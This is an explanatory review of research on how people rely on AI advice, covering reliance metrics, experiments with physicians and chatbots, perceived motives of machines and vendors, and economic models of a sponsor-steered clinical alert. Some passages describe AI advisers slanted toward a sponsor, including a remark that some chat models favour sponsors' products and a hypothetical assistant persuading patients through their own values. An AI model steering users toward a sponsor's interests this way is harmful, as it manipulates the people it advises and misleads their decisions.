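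Measuring over-reliance alone is also misleading. Label B cuts the rate of following wrong outputs from 80% to 60%, which looks like an improvement if nobody counts the right outputs that doctors rejected. Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of their 22 experiments reported an over-reliance rate but only eight reported an under-reliance rate.

A change in accuracy also doesn't prove that discrimination has changed. If the AI were right in only 40 of the 100 cases, and doctors followed the same percentages of right and wrong outputs as before, they would make 50 correct decisions with label A and 54 with label B. Doctors who saw label B would do better because they followed a poor AI less often, but they would be no better at spotting its errors. Berger and colleagues describe the opposite situation in an experiment on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was 87% accurate and people working alone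 were 51% accurate. Those people could have done much better just by following the AI more often.

### Testing for a change in discrimination

A regression with an interaction term can test whether a label changes discrimination. Let R be 1 when an output is right and 0 when it is wrong. Let L be 0 under label A and 1 under the label being compared with it. The probability that a doctor follows an output is then:

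> P(follow) = b₀ + b₁R + b₂L + b₃(R × L)

- b₀ is the rate of following wrong outputs under label A, which is 0.80.
- b₁ is discrimination under label A: 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15.
- b₂ is the change in following wrong outputs under the new label. It is −0.20 for B and −0.50 for C.
- b₃ is the change in discrimination. It is (0.75 − 0.60) − 0.15 = 0 for B, and (0.95 − 0.30) − 0.15 = +0.50 for C.

The interaction coefficient b₃ shows whether the label is a moderator. Without the interaction term, the model would estimate one average effect per label, −0.20 for B and −0.10 for C, which is just the difference in agreement rates.

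Because following is a yes-or-no outcome, many researchers use logistic regression instead, which has the same terms but predicts the logarithm of the odds:

> ln[P ÷ (1 − P)] = g₀ + g₁R + g₂L + g₃(R × L)

On this scale, labels A and B do differ in discrimination. Under A, the odds of following a right output are 95 to 5, or 19, and the odds of following a wrong one are 80 to 20, or 4, so their ratio is 4.75. Under B, the odds are 3 and 1.5, so the ratio is 2. The interaction g₃ for B is therefore ln(2 ÷ 4.75), or about −0.87. For C, it is about +2.23.

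The two scales give different results for B because a 20-point drop is larger in log-odds when it starts nearer the top of the range. Doctors reject five times as many right outputs under B as under A (25% compared with 5%), but only twice as many wrong ones (40% compared with 20%). Signal detection gives a similar result to log-odds, with a d′ of 0.80 under A, 0.42 under B and 2.17 under C.

So one researcher could correctly report that label B left discrimination unchanged, and another that it made discrimination worse, from the same data, depending on the scale. Percentage points are more useful to a hospital because they convert directly into numbers of good and bad decisions. B doesn't improve discrimination on either scale, while C improves it on both. Researchers should choose a scale before they see the data, and publish the underlying percentages so that readers can check the other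 scale.

A real analysis also has to account for each doctor judging many cases and each case going to many doctors, usually by including terms for doctor and case. The harder problem is that an accurate AI produces few wrong outputs, and an estimate of discrimination depends on them as much as on the right ones. Experimenters can add errors, but participants may then notice that the AI is unreliable and distrust it for that reason rather than because of the vendor.

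### What people do when nobody mentions the vendor

Researchers need to know how people behave without a vendor label before they can tell what the label changes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with a total of 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. Only some had access to AI advice. The researchers never named the model, and chose questions that it nearly always got wrong.

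In experiment 1a, participants could query the model live, while experiment 1b and the later experiments used answers it had given earlier. In experiments 2 to 4, half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". In experiments 3 and 4, they saw a reminder of this with every question. The advice appeared automatically in experiment 4, but participants had to ask for it in the others.

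| Experiment | People | "I don't know": no AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With AI available, people almost stopped admitting ignorance, and they did worse. Across experiments 2 to 4, when no money was at stake, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. Since people with AI answered more questions and got fewer right, they must sometimes have followed the advice when their own answer would have been correct. In experiment 2, average confidence without money at stake rose from about 30 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100 when AI was available.

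Money made people somewhat more careful. In experiment 3, it reduced the number of questions on which they asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. In experiment 4, it doubled the share of correct answers among people with AI from 7% to 14%, about half the 27% that people achieved without AI. The researchers predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people said "I don't know", but found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

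This is strong behavioural evidence of over-reliance, although people could win or lose at most 60 cents. The experiments can't show whether people distinguished right outputs from wrong ones, because almost none were right. Money may have helped people recognise bad advice, as under label C, or made them warier of all advice, as under label B. The experiments also had no group that received the same wrong answers from a person or a website, so some of the effect may come from seeing any confident answer on the screen. The result still matters for a clinic, where saying "I don't know" can mean ordering a test or asking a colleague.

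Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology both right and wrong AI advice on 16 written questions each. For each question, the physicians recorded their own answer, saw an AI's answer with citations to medical sources, and judged whether the sources supported it. They could then revise their original answer, so each physician served as their own control.

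The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, 17 of them when the AI was wrong. They adopted the AI's answer in 64% of the cases where it was right and they had started out wrong (110 of 171), and gave up their own answer in 35% of the cases where they had started out right and the AI was wrong (17 of 48). This 29-point difference shows that they distinguished good advice from bad, though they still followed a substantial share of the bad advice.

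Physicians followed the AI more often, but were worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, when they thought at least one cited source supported its answer. In those cases, they adopted right answers 77% of the time and gave up their own right answers for wrong advice 65% of the time, a gap of 12 points. When they saw no support, the figures were 34% and 8%, a gap of 26 points. But the figures for wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't randomly assign good and bad citations, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

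Some of the overall gain might also have come from taking a second look at the question, since no group did so without advice. The research team built the AI it tested. The questions came from medical benchmarks, so no patient was at risk.

Rosbach and colleagues found that their pathology experts abandoned a correct first judgement for wrong AI advice about 7% of the time, and they cite rates of 6% to 11% from other medical fields. Such rates are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. Chanda's physicians gave up 17 right answers for wrong advice, which is 35% of the cases where this could have happened but 2% of all 736 decisions. Rosbach's experts also made their two estimates at least two weeks apart, and some of their judgements would probably have changed without any advice.

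Under-reliance can be just as common. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions about subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When people's own answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Küper's dermatologists switched even less often, while Chanda's physicians switched much more often, in 64% of cases where the AI was right and 35% where it was wrong.

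These studies used different AI systems, tasks and ways of presenting advice, so they provide no general baseline for comparison with reliance under a vendor label. An experiment on vendors needs its own control group that sees the same outputs but is told nothing about the vendor.

### Skepticism, verification and reliance

Even good measures of reliance don't explain why someone followed an output or rejected it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people deal with false AI answers, separate three things that studies often run together:

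- Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking.
- Verification is checking the answer against another source. People can attempt it without finding the error.
- Reliance is whether the answer affects the decision.

A doctor who is skeptical of the anticoagulant alert may still follow it. She may try to verify the dose, but misread the guideline and accept a wrong recommendation. Or she may dismiss the alert without checking it. If the alert was wrong, she would score the same on a measure of reliance as a colleague who found the error.

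This distinction may explain why one vendor label might work like B and another like C. Skepticism alone gives doctors a reason to reject more outputs, whether right or wrong. To reject mainly the wrong ones, they need a way to identify them, such as their own knowledge, a visible inconsistency, or a check they have time to finish.

Experiments with cues other than vendor labels have produced both patterns. Blanchard and colleagues describe one by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI advice. A disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but generally didn't help people rely on the right outputs. But when Cabrera and others (2023) told people where an AI tended to fail, they detected errors better and relied on the AI more appropriately.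 A general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people more skeptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific false claims. The same gap between opinion and reliance appears in research on disclosure.

Few studies measure the steps before reliance. All 18 studies in Blanchard's table examined reliance, but six examined verification and only two examined skepticism. Researchers often infer from lower reliance that people became more skeptical, which assumes a link between skepticism and reliance that needs testing.

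There is even less evidence on AI advisers like those that hospitals and airlines offer to the public. Blanchard and colleagues call a system "organization-backed" if users reasonably take it to be giving information on an organisation's behalf, as with a service chatbot or a medical assistant. They found few direct studies of how people respond to such systems' errors in real settings. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks such as quizzes, product searches and trip planning. These experiments can show how people respond to a wrong answer, but not how patients respond when it comes from a hospital they already trust.

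Many of these advisers are chatbots, which make reliance harder to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the usual measures assume a single recommendation that is either right or wrong, while a chatbot's answer may be partly right and may develop over several exchanges. If a doctor accepts a chatbot's argument about kidney function but chooses a different drug than it recommends, it is unclear whether she relied on the chatbot. The researchers suggest recording whether people click on sources, how much of the AI's text they keep, and whether they achieve their goals.

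Such records would show whether users tried to verify the chatbot's answers, but researchers would need to ask users separately about any suspicions of the organisation behind it. Blanchard and colleagues note that the organisation posting a disclaimer also markets the system, and that its marketing can suppress the skepticism the disclaimer should encourage. They found no research on whether users see an organisation's citations, disclaimers and expressions of uncertainty as credible or manipulative.

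## What users infer about motives, and how it changes their behaviour

A doctor who wonders why an alert puts one brand of anticoagulant first may be wondering what the vendor wants, what the designers built the alert to do, or what motives the alert itself has. People readily ask about the motives of a chatbot that writes "I" and expresses concern for a patient, though the same question seems odd for a simple box with a button. The three answers can differ, and most experiments on perceived motives cover only one of them.

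### Three beliefs about motives

Beliefs about the vendor are about what the people selling the product hope to gain or achieve. Beliefs about the system's purpose are about the goal its designers set for it. Beliefs about the AI's own motives are whatever users read into its behaviour, and they matter if users act on them, even if the AI has no motives.

Three hypothetical products show how these can come apart.

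| Product | What the vendor wants | What the designers built it to do | What the AI seems to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored anticoagulant alert | To keep the sponsor's payments | Put the sponsor's brand first | Nothing |
| Sepsis warning from a teaching hospital | Fewer deaths from infection | Predict which patients earlier doctors treated for sepsis | Nothing |
| Mental-health chatbot sold by subscription | Subscribers who stay | Keep conversations going | To comfort the user |

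A doctor is right to trust the teaching hospital's motives, but the warning will still miss the kind of patient earlier doctors missed. A subscriber who finds the chatbot caring is describing its manner accurately but may be wrong about why it keeps asking questions.

A user who knows what the vendor wants can check the outputs the vendor gains from. If she also knows the design goal, she can check cases where that goal and the patient's interest differ. Her impression of the AI's own motives probably helps her least in deciding what to check, because a chatbot tends to sound just as concerned when it is wrong as when it is right.

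### One chatbot, three descriptions

Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, tested the effect of beliefs about an AI's own motives. Their 310 participants talked to a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, the researchers told each person, at random, that the chatbot had no motives, that it cared about the user's well-being, or that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive the user (as summarised in MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*). What people were told did not affect the software, which was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, for 160 people and ELIZA, a much simpler rule-based program from the 1960s, for the other 150.

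Afterwards, the researchers asked people what they thought the chatbot's motive was. Most people agreed with the description they had read if it said the chatbot was caring (88%) or had no motives (79%), but only 44% of those who had read that it was manipulative agreed. Liu suggests that the negative description prompted people to form their own opinion.

The descriptions also changed how people rated the GPT-3 chatbot, on scales from 1 to 7:

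| Statement | Described as having no motives | Described as manipulative | Described as caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| The agent is empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| I would recommend it to a friend | 3.89 | 3.83 | 4.83 |
| It gave effective mental-health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| It was generally helpful | 4.24 | 4.50 | 4.96 |

The three groups differed significantly on every statement except the last. The caring description raised people's opinion of both the adviser and its advice compared with the no-motives description. The manipulative description lowered the rating for trustworthiness by about 0.8 points but left the rating for the advice almost unchanged. People seem to have doubted the chatbot's intentions without thinking much less of its advice. If people's behaviour depends more on their view of the advice than of the adviser,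 a warning about motives could reduce trust but have little effect on reliance.

For ELIZA, the descriptions made no significant difference to trust. All three groups rated its trustworthiness at about 2 out of 7, and nearly everyone found it repetitive and often nonsensical. A favourable description evidently doesn't make people trust a chatbot that works badly.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also grouped people by the motive they ended up perceiving. GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot was caring rated its trustworthiness at 5.17 on average, while those who thought it was manipulative rated it at 2.38. This 2.8-point gap is about twice the 1.3-point gap between the groups randomly assigned to read the caring and manipulative descriptions. But people's final impressions were not randomised, and a bad conversation may have led some users to think the chatbot was manipulative. Gurney, Pynadath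 and Wang (2023) found a similar effect in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*. Users who got better results with an AI agent later gave it higher ratings for benevolence and integrity, as well as ability. The 1.3-point gap is therefore the better estimate of how a belief about motives affects trust.

The researchers recorded only one behaviour, how people talked, and scored the emotional tone of each message with two automatic measures. When GPT-3 users perceived manipulation, their messages grew more negative as the conversation went on, and so did the chatbot's replies. MIT News describes a feedback loop that also works in the other direction, in which users who believed the chatbot was caring drew warmer replies from it. The evidence for the positive direction is weaker, because those users' own messages showed no significant trend on either measure and the chatbot's replies became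 significantly more positive on only one.

None of this shows whether people followed the chatbot's advice. The questionnaire didn't ask about this, and the researchers didn't include both correct and incorrect recommendations to see which ones people would accept. The suggestion in MIT News that a flattering description might lead people to follow incorrect advice is therefore a prediction. Participants were also judging the chatbot on behalf of a friend, so they had little to lose.

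The result is also early, and comes from a model several generations behind current ones. Descriptions mattered for GPT-3 but not for ELIZA, so they might matter even more for today's far more capable chatbots. But many people now have years of experience with chatbots and may take less notice of a one-sentence description.

### Robots that state their intentions

Researchers have used security robots to study situations with higher imagined stakes, because a guard can use force. The experiments vary the robot's "stated social intent", which is what people are told about how it intends to treat those around it.

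*Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) reports an experiment in which 320 people watched a video of a robot checking visitors' credentials. The robot let verified visitors in and sent the others back to a checkpoint. It used a non-lethal weapon on one of the three visitors, an actor working with the researchers. The researchers combined two levels of reliability with four versions of the stated intent.

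The robot's reliability affected both how trustworthy people thought it was and how willing they were to make themselves vulnerable to it. Stated intent affected only how trustworthy they thought it was. As with the manipulative chatbot, information about motives changed people's opinion of the machine more readily than it changed what they would let it do.

*The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (Lyons, Jessup and Vo, 2024) reports a later experiment with 340 people recruited online, which compared a robot with benevolent intent to one intent on protecting itself. This time, people trusted the benevolent robot more. The experiment also varied how much authority the robot had to make its own decisions, and found signs that intent mattered most when the robot had discretion. That makes sense, because a robot that can only apply fixed rules cannot act on its intentions. By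 the same reasoning, a doctor should care more about the motives behind an alert when it chooses among brands than when it looks up a maximum dose in a published table.

In both experiments, people were more comfortable with the robot in military settings than in public places. Participants judged a robot they would never meet, so the evidence concerns attitudes and stated intentions. The descriptions were also about the robot, not the manufacturer. A manufacturer could program a guard robot to be kind to visitors mainly to increase sales, and neither experiment examined how people would react to learning that.

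### Inferring what an adviser values from its reasons

Users are seldom told a chatbot's motives, but they do see the reasons it gives. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 121 people chose among three AI advisers that differed in whether their conclusions and reasons matched the user's values.

Participants first filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a presentation at work. For someone who put caring for others above achievement, the three advisers replied along these lines:

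- One shared both the decision and the reasons: go, because being there shows that you care.
- One shared only the decision: go, because turning up will strengthen your reputation.
- One shared only the reasons: stay home, because looking after a friendship also means not overextending yourself.

When asked which adviser they would consult about a similar problem, people chose the one that agreed with their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that agreed with both 31% of the time, and the one that agreed with only their decision 29% of the time. So agreeing with users' decisions is neither the only way nor the best way for an AI to win their favour.

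These results don't show that people simply look for an adviser with the right values. If they did, the adviser that shared both their values and their preferred decision should have beaten the one that shared only the decision, but there was no significant difference between them. People may instead have liked hearing the other side of the case put in terms they accept. One weakness in the design is that the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire rather than asking for it, so the "opposing" advice may sometimes have been what the person wanted to hear.

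The preference faded when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job applicants. No adviser was then a clear favourite. Participants turned down all three in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, in 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. Consulting and acting are easier to compare with each other than with drafting, because Park and colleagues used the same six tasks for both. Participants with stronger values were also more likely to refuse help with drafting. The top third refused it in 41% of choices, compared with 16% for the bottom third.

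The experiment studied how people choose an adviser, which comes before relying on one, and its dilemmas had no correct answers, so it can't show whether shared reasons lead people into mistakes. But it suggests how an adviser could steer people without seeming to have an agenda. A drug's hidden sponsor might persuade a patient more effectively through an assistant that argues from the patient's own wish to avoid hospital visits than through one that praises the drug, whether or not the argument is sound.

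### Human advisers who show trust

The best behavioural evidence on how goodwill affects reliance comes from advice between people. *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025) reports four experiments and a scenario study, with 1,599 people in all, on whether people follow advisers who have shown trust in them.

Each experiment began with a game. The adviser had ten points and could show trust by sending the participant all ten, or distrust by sending only one. The researchers tripled whatever the adviser sent, and the participant would decide later how much to give back. The participant then did an unrelated task with advice from the same person.

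In one version of the experiment, 184 participants saw a grid of 400 coloured cells for one second and judged which of two colours was more common. Their advisers had seen it for eight seconds. When the adviser disagreed, participants switched to the adviser's answer 62.5% of the time if the adviser had trusted them and 37.6% of the time if not. This is a large effect for an irrelevant cue, since the adviser's trust was unrelated to anyone's eyesight.

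Another version tested whether the effect depends on the quality of the advice. The 404 participants estimated the average of 100 numbers after seeing ten of them. Their advisers had seen either 20 of the numbers or only five. Haran and Weisel calculated that, on the weight-of-advice scale from 0 to 1, advice from the well-informed advisers deserved a weight of 0.72 and advice from the poorly informed ones deserved 0.31.

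Participants gave more weight to advice from trusting advisers, by about the same amount whether the adviser was well or poorly informed. This brought them closer to the ideal weight when the adviser was well informed, though still short of it, and took them well past it when the adviser was poorly informed. Participants with distrusting advisers gave good advice far too little weight and poor advice about the right amount. Haran and Weisel conclude that the adviser's trust neither improved nor harmed calibration. A display of trust had the opposite effect to vendor label B, discussed earlier, in that it led people to follow more advice regardless of its quality.

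A third version, with 609 people, helps explain why. Participants also gave more weight to advice from someone they had seen trust another person. But when one person trusted them and a different person advised them, the trust had no significant effect on how they used the advice. The effect came from what participants concluded about the adviser, not just from the pleasure of being trusted. Across comparable conditions in three experiments, participants thought trusting advisers had given about one more accurate answer out of eight than distrusting advisers, although the advice was the same. Participants seem to have inferred skill from a sign of goodwill, which fits Lee and See's argument that people infer one basis of trust from another.

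In the scenario study, 202 employed professionals imagined a senior colleague who either let them lead an important presentation or gave it to someone else. His choice affected how willing they were to take his later advice, partly because it changed how competent they thought he was and partly because they wanted to return the favour.

All of these advisers were human. A vendor could easily write software that tells a doctor she knows her patient best, but we don't know whether she would then follow its advice more. She is less likely to feel that she owes something to a program than to a person. She might still judge the program's quality by its manner, as participants did when they watched an adviser trust a stranger.

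### The impartial machine and the company's agent

Two predictions about how people respond to AI advice rest on different assumptions about how they see software. The impartial-machine prediction is that people think software has no interests of its own, so they suspect it less than a human in the same position and follow advice they would have questioned from the human. The company-agent prediction is that people see software as an instrument of its owner, so they suspect the company and don't trust the software more for having no interests of its own.

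The two predictions concern different beliefs, one about the AI and the other about its vendor, so a person can hold both beliefs. The predictions conflict about what that person will do when the AI makes a questionable recommendation.

*Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) provides much of the evidence that people see AI as impartial. It found that customers accepted a worse-than-expected offer more readily, and were more satisfied with it, when it came from an AI rather than a human. They responded better to a better-than-expected offer when it came from a human. The researchers' explanation is that people infer weaker intentions from an AI, so they see it as less greedy when it raises a price and less kind when it lowers one. "The A.I. is impartial," Garvey says in WXYZ's *Chatbots better than humans for delivering bad news, study finds*, a local television report.

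*Bad news?*, a summary of the five online experiments in the marketing newsletter Science Says, gives some figures. People were 1.25 times as likely to accept an unexpectedly high Uber fare when an obvious AI quoted it. They were 2.6 times as likely to accept an unexpectedly high price for a resold concert ticket from a plain bot as from one with a human name and picture. Both ticket sellers were bots, so this second comparison shows the effect of human likeness, not of being an AI. People were 1.17 times as likely to accept a better-than-expected ticket price from a human as from a bot.

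Uber uses an algorithm to set fares in the company's interest. A customer who forgives a high fare because a machine can't be greedy overlooks the company that profits from it. Garvey and colleagues call this a blind spot and question whether businesses should exploit it. A doctor would make the same mistake by accepting an alert's suggestion of a sponsored brand on the grounds that software can't want a commission.

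People do suspect machines in some circumstances, however. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in *Too good to be true*, had either a young man or a small humanoid robot offer people a cookie, in some cases with $2 for eating it. Earlier research had found that such a payment puts people off, because they imagine a hidden drawback to explain it. Psychologists call these imagined drawbacks phantom costs. Online, 466 Americans saw a picture of the man or the robot and said what they would do. At a New Zealand university, 224 passers-by met one of them and really did take the cookie or leave it, without knowing that they were in an experiment. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. The paper's regression gives these acceptance rates:

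| Who made the offer | Cookie alone | Cookie and $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man in a picture | 26% | 12% |
| Robot in a picture | 53% | 40% |
| Man in person | 65% | 24% |
| Robot in person | 61% | 30% |

The money reduced acceptance in all four rows. The robot had a clear advantage over the man when people saw them in pictures, as the impartial-machine prediction implies, but no significant advantage in person. It is hard to say why, because the people who met the robot were also mostly students, about 16 years younger on average than the online group, and were making a real choice instead of imagining one. Results from online scenarios with robots may therefore not hold when people deal with one directly.

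The experiment also doesn't show whom or what people suspected. They may have thought that the robot had a hidden motive, that a prankster had sent it, or just that something was wrong with the cookies. The robot used the same script as the man, saying it had cookies left over from a meal with friends, and that claim alone might make a person wary.

*People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by asking about each possible culprit separately. Its experiment is the most direct test of the two predictions. In it, 855 Americans imagined buying a used car worth $30,000 from either Tim, a salesman, or Salesbot, a robot. The seller offered the car for either $29,900, about 5% off the list price, or $5,000, about 85% off, and gave no reason. The seller set the price independently in half the scenarios and had to negotiate it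 with Steve, the dealership manager, in the other half.

People rated the salesman's self-interest at 5.28 out of 7 and the robot's at 2.77, which strongly supports the belief behind the impartial-machine prediction. Even so, an 85% discount made people more suspicious than a 5% discount did, whether the offer came from the robot or the salesman. The table shows the increase in suspicion for each, in points on a seven-point scale.

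| What people suspected | Salesman | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong with the car | 1.53 | 0.88 |
| The seller has a hidden agenda | 1.34 | 0.56 |
| The manager has a hidden agenda | 1.10 | 0.51 |

The last row matters most for vendors. As the company-agent prediction implies, people were suspicious of the person behind the robot who stood to gain. But they suspected the robot's manager less than the salesman's manager, by almost half a point at the large discount. If they had simply moved their suspicion from the robot to its manager, they should have suspected him more.

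People suspected the salesman's manager about half a point more when the salesman had to clear prices with him, as one would expect if they were looking for whoever made the decision. Their suspicion of the robot's manager did not depend on how much control he had. Perhaps people hold a dealership responsible for its robot's prices whatever role the robot is given, or perhaps they don't think much about who is behind a machine unless something prompts them to.

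People were also more willing to buy the suspiciously cheap car from the robot, with odds of buying 2.25 times as high as with the salesman. At the ordinary price, the kind of seller made no difference. So the robot's apparent lack of self-interest mattered only when the offer gave people a reason to ask about motives. The low price increased purchases from both sellers, although Lebrun and colleagues found that suspicion prevented some. Participants were not spending real money.

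This evidence supports the impartial-machine prediction that people suspect a machine less than a human who makes the same offer, at least in imagined encounters. It also supports the company-agent prediction that some suspicion falls on the people behind the machine. Which prediction fits a particular product better seems to depend partly on its design. Garvey and colleagues found that people infer stronger intentions when a machine is more humanlike. Lebrun's participants rated the robot that set its own prices almost a point higher for self-interest than the supervised one, though the descriptions also made the self-pricing robot sound more competent. Lyons and colleagues likewise found that intent matters more when a robot has discretion.

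None of these experiments gave people an AI from a named company with a known stake in the answer, and none counted right and wrong recommendations separately. Studies of hidden sponsorship and disclosed incentives come closer. For now, the car and ticket experiments suggest that a plain alert, with no name, face or apparent freedom to choose, is least likely to make a doctor think about motives. If that holds in a clinic, doctors would resist a sponsor's influence less in a plain alert than in advice from a talkative assistant or a sales representative.

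## How far a known motive should change reliance

Doctors may be careless if they ignore a sponsor's payment, but they may also miss good advice if they dismiss everything a sponsored alert recommends. To judge either response, we need a standard for how much a motive should change the weight of advice. Psychologists and economists studied this question with human advisers long before software gave advice. Their work suggests that the right amount of suspicion depends heavily on whether the advice favors the adviser's interests.

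### Not knowing and not telling

Advice can mislead because the adviser is wrong about the facts, or because the adviser knows the facts but misreports them. In the terms of Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), a listener who expects the first problem expects a knowledge bias, and one who doubts the adviser's willingness to report the facts accurately expects a reporting bias.

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment behind the distinction. All participants read a speech favouring the environment by a lawyer running for mayor of a small town where the main employer was polluting a river. Some learned that the lawyer had past ties to either industry or environmental groups, which suggested a knowledge bias. Others learned that the audience was either company workers, or environmentalists and tourism businesses, which suggested a reporting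 bias.

A lawyer who took the environmentalist side seemed sincere but narrow-minded if he had an environmentalist past, and insincere if he was addressing environmentalists. In both cases he persuaded people less than a lawyer who argued against the views his background or audience would suggest. Wood's explanation is that a speaker's background or audience can account for what he says, so listeners have less reason to credit the facts. If he argues against both, the facts are the most likely remaining explanation.

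The evidence concerns opinions about a fictional town, and Wood notes that similar studies did not always find the effect. In one, a speaker who argued as expected persuaded people just as well as a speaker they knew nothing about.

Both biases could affect the anticoagulant alert. If the vendor's only data on the brand come from the sponsor's trials, the vendor may honestly overrate the brand. If the vendor's data favour a rival drug but the alert still lists the sponsor's brand first, the vendor is slanting the report. Better data would correct the knowledge bias but not the slant.

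### Why diverging interests cost information

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an adviser with a known bias can communicate. Suppose the best dose for a patient is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 mg. Only the vendor knows the best dose, and because it profits from larger doses, it wants the doctor to prescribe 12 mg more.

If the doctor believed whatever figure the alert gave, the vendor would add 12 mg. If she subtracted 12 mg, the vendor would have a reason to add more, so exact figures would stop being credible. A coarse report can still be credible, and the most informative one here has two messages, "low" when the best dose is below 26 mg and "high" when it is above. The doctor responds with the middle of the reported range, 13 mg or 63 mg. At the border, where the best dose is 26 mg, the vendor wants 38 mg, which is equally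 far from 13 and 63, so it gains nothing by switching messages.

The number of ranges falls as interests diverge. The formula in Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), *Truthful AI Advisors*, allows seven ranges for a slant of 1 mg on this scale, four for 4 mg, three for 8 mg and two for 12 mg. From 25 mg upwards only one range remains, so the advice carries no information. At 12 mg, the "low" message covers 26 mg and the "high" message covers 74 mg, so advice that goes against the vendor's interest tells the doctor more.

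In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof but confirmed the theorem. The theorem applies when advisers face no direct expense or penalty for what they say, nobody can verify the advice, and both sides know the adviser's bias and respond to it strategically. A vendor who fears a lawsuit or values honesty may convey more information than the theorem predicts.

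### A recommendation that a sponsor may have steered

The doctor rarely knows for certain that an alert is slanted. Suppose that before seeing the alert, she thinks there is a 30% chance that a drug is right for her patient. An unbiased tool recommends the drug for 90% of the patients it suits and 10% of those it doesn't. A steered tool recommends it for everyone. Let *s* be the probability she assigns to her tool being steered.

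The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a recommendation as evidence. It is the chance of seeing the recommendation if the drug suits the patient, divided by the chance of seeing it if the drug doesn't:

> likelihood ratio = (0.9 + 0.1s) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9s)

Multiplying her starting odds (30 to 70, or 0.43) by this ratio gives her new odds. If the chance of steering is 20%, the ratio is 0.92 ÷ 0.28, or 3.3. Her odds rise to 1.41, a probability of 58%.

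| Chance of steering | Likelihood ratio of a recommendation | Chance the drug is right after a recommendation | Chance the drug is right after advice against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 79% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 58% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 43% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 1 | 30% | (never happens) |

The last column doesn't change because a steered tool never advises against the drug. A doctor who sees such advice knows that it came from an honest tool, however suspicious she was beforehand. In the formula, the chance of honesty cancels out:

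> likelihood ratio of advice against = [(1 − s) × 0.1] ÷ [(1 − s) × 0.9] = 1/9

Economic models of other advisers give the same result. In the final round of the advice game in *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), a biased adviser always recommends the same decision, so a listener who hears the opposite advice knows the adviser is unbiased. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, found that when investors are unsure of an analyst's incentives, an honest analyst can credibly deliver bad news about a stock under certain conditions, but never good news.

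A known motive therefore justifies discounting the advice that serves it, but not distrusting every output equally. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of steering at 50%. If she discounted advice against the drug as much as advice for it, then after the system advised against the drug, she would think it had a 20% chance of being right when the true figure is 4.5%. She would be behaving like the doctors under vendor label B, who became warier of both right and wrong outputs.

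A doctor should be warier of all advice from a vendor with poor data, but mainly of the self-serving advice from a vendor with good data and a sponsor. A tool built on poor data might recommend the drug to 60% of suitable patients and 40% of unsuitable ones, which would make its advice weak evidence in both directions. A recommendation would raise the chance that the drug was suitable to 39%, and advice against it would lower that chance only to 22%.

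The hard part in practice is choosing a value for *s*. A payment proves that the vendor has a motive, but not that the vendor acted on it, though some chat models do favour sponsors' products. How often the tool recommends the drug offers a clue. An unsteered tool would recommend this drug to 34% of patients and a steered one to all of them, so one recommendation should raise a 20% suspicion of steering to 42%, and three in a row for different patients should raise it to 86%.

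At one point between 1996 and 2000, stock analysts' "buy" ratings outnumbered "sell" ratings by more than 35 to 1, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better*. As the title indicates, "buy" ratings fared better when they came from brokers who rarely issued them. A hospital can likewise count an alert's recommendations across thousands of patients, but a single doctor will usually see too few to judge how readily the alert makes them.

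### Whether people discount in this way

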